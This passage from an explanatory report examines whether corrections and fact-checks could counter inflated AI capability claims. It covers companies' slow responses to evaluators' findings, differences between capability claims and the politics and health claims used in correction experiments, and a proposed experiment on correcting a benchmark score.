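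Even so, companies have good reasons to advertise their fixes. If they had fixed most of the 154 problems, it would be surprising for them to have said so little. More importantly, outsiders can't tell whether a problem has been fixed. An evaluator who reports a weakness and hears nothing has to test the model again to find out whether it is still there, and may no longer have access.

Governments also put little pressure on companies. The Belfer Center found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action. The center suggests formal rules for responding to findings and following them up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Most AI evaluators can only publish another report, whereas an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft until the manufacturer fixes a fault.

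These findings are about safety hazards, so they don't directly show how companies respond when somebody corrects an inflated score. A false score may be easier to correct, because changing a number on a web page takes little effort. OpenAI, for example, revised its Astra announcement within hours. Nyhan and Reifler's letters also relied on a threat that legislators could take seriously, since PolitiFact was already rating politicians in their states. No fact-checking desk is known for rating AI developers this way, so the threat is probably weaker for them.

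### Would it work for claims about AI?

The experiments described here tested corrections about politics, health, climate, sport and trivia, not AI capabilities. Applying their results to capability claims is therefore an inference, and capability claims differ from the ones tested in ways that probably matter. The last column of this table is a guess based on those differences.

| | Claims in the experiments | Capability claims | Probable effect on a correction |
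|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mostly settled and public | Often disputed, or held by the developer | Weaker, because the checker can't simply call the claim false |
| Extent of the error | Usually the whole claim is false | Often a true number lacks a condition | Weaker, because the correction leaves part of the claim standing |
| Shelf life | Most of the claims stay false | The claim may come true within months | The correction itself can become misleading |
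| Familiarity | Everyday subjects | Technical terms and unfamiliar tests | Uncertain |

The claims that Porter and Wood tested illustrate the first difference. According to IDDP's *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*, a summary from George Washington University, the two claims they tested in all four countries were one that salt water kills Covid-19 and one about "global cooling". A fact-checker can refute either with public evidence that hardly any expert disputes. By contrast, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated depended heavily on its assumptions. Someone who had read only "about twice as fast" would learn from a good correction that the figure was uncertain, and the experiments don't show how people respond to that kind of correction.

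Capability claims are also often partly true. OpenAI's 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was a real score, and a correction could only add the lower score from the standard harness. Walter and colleagues' result for partial refutations suggests that such a correction would have less effect than a flat denial. But readers would have less to unlearn, and may accept a missing detail more easily than being told that the whole claim is false. It is still unclear which of these matters more.

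The biggest difference may be that AI claims go out of date quickly. Bloom's correction was right in October 2025, but by January 2026 an AI had solved an Erdős problem by its own work. Anyone who remembered the correction as "AI can't solve open Erdős problems" was wrong within three months. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down has also become outdated. When claims change this fast, forgetting a correction within weeks isn't entirely bad. A correction that names the model version and the test date is less likely to mislead someone who finds it a year later.

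An inexpensive experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could show people OpenAI's 99.9% score, then randomly assign them to see a "Half True" label, a sentence giving both scores and naming the two harnesses, or no correction. They could ask participants what they think Astra can do and whether they would pay for it, both immediately and two weeks later. Including professional software buyers would show whether corrections affect the readers whose decisions matter most.
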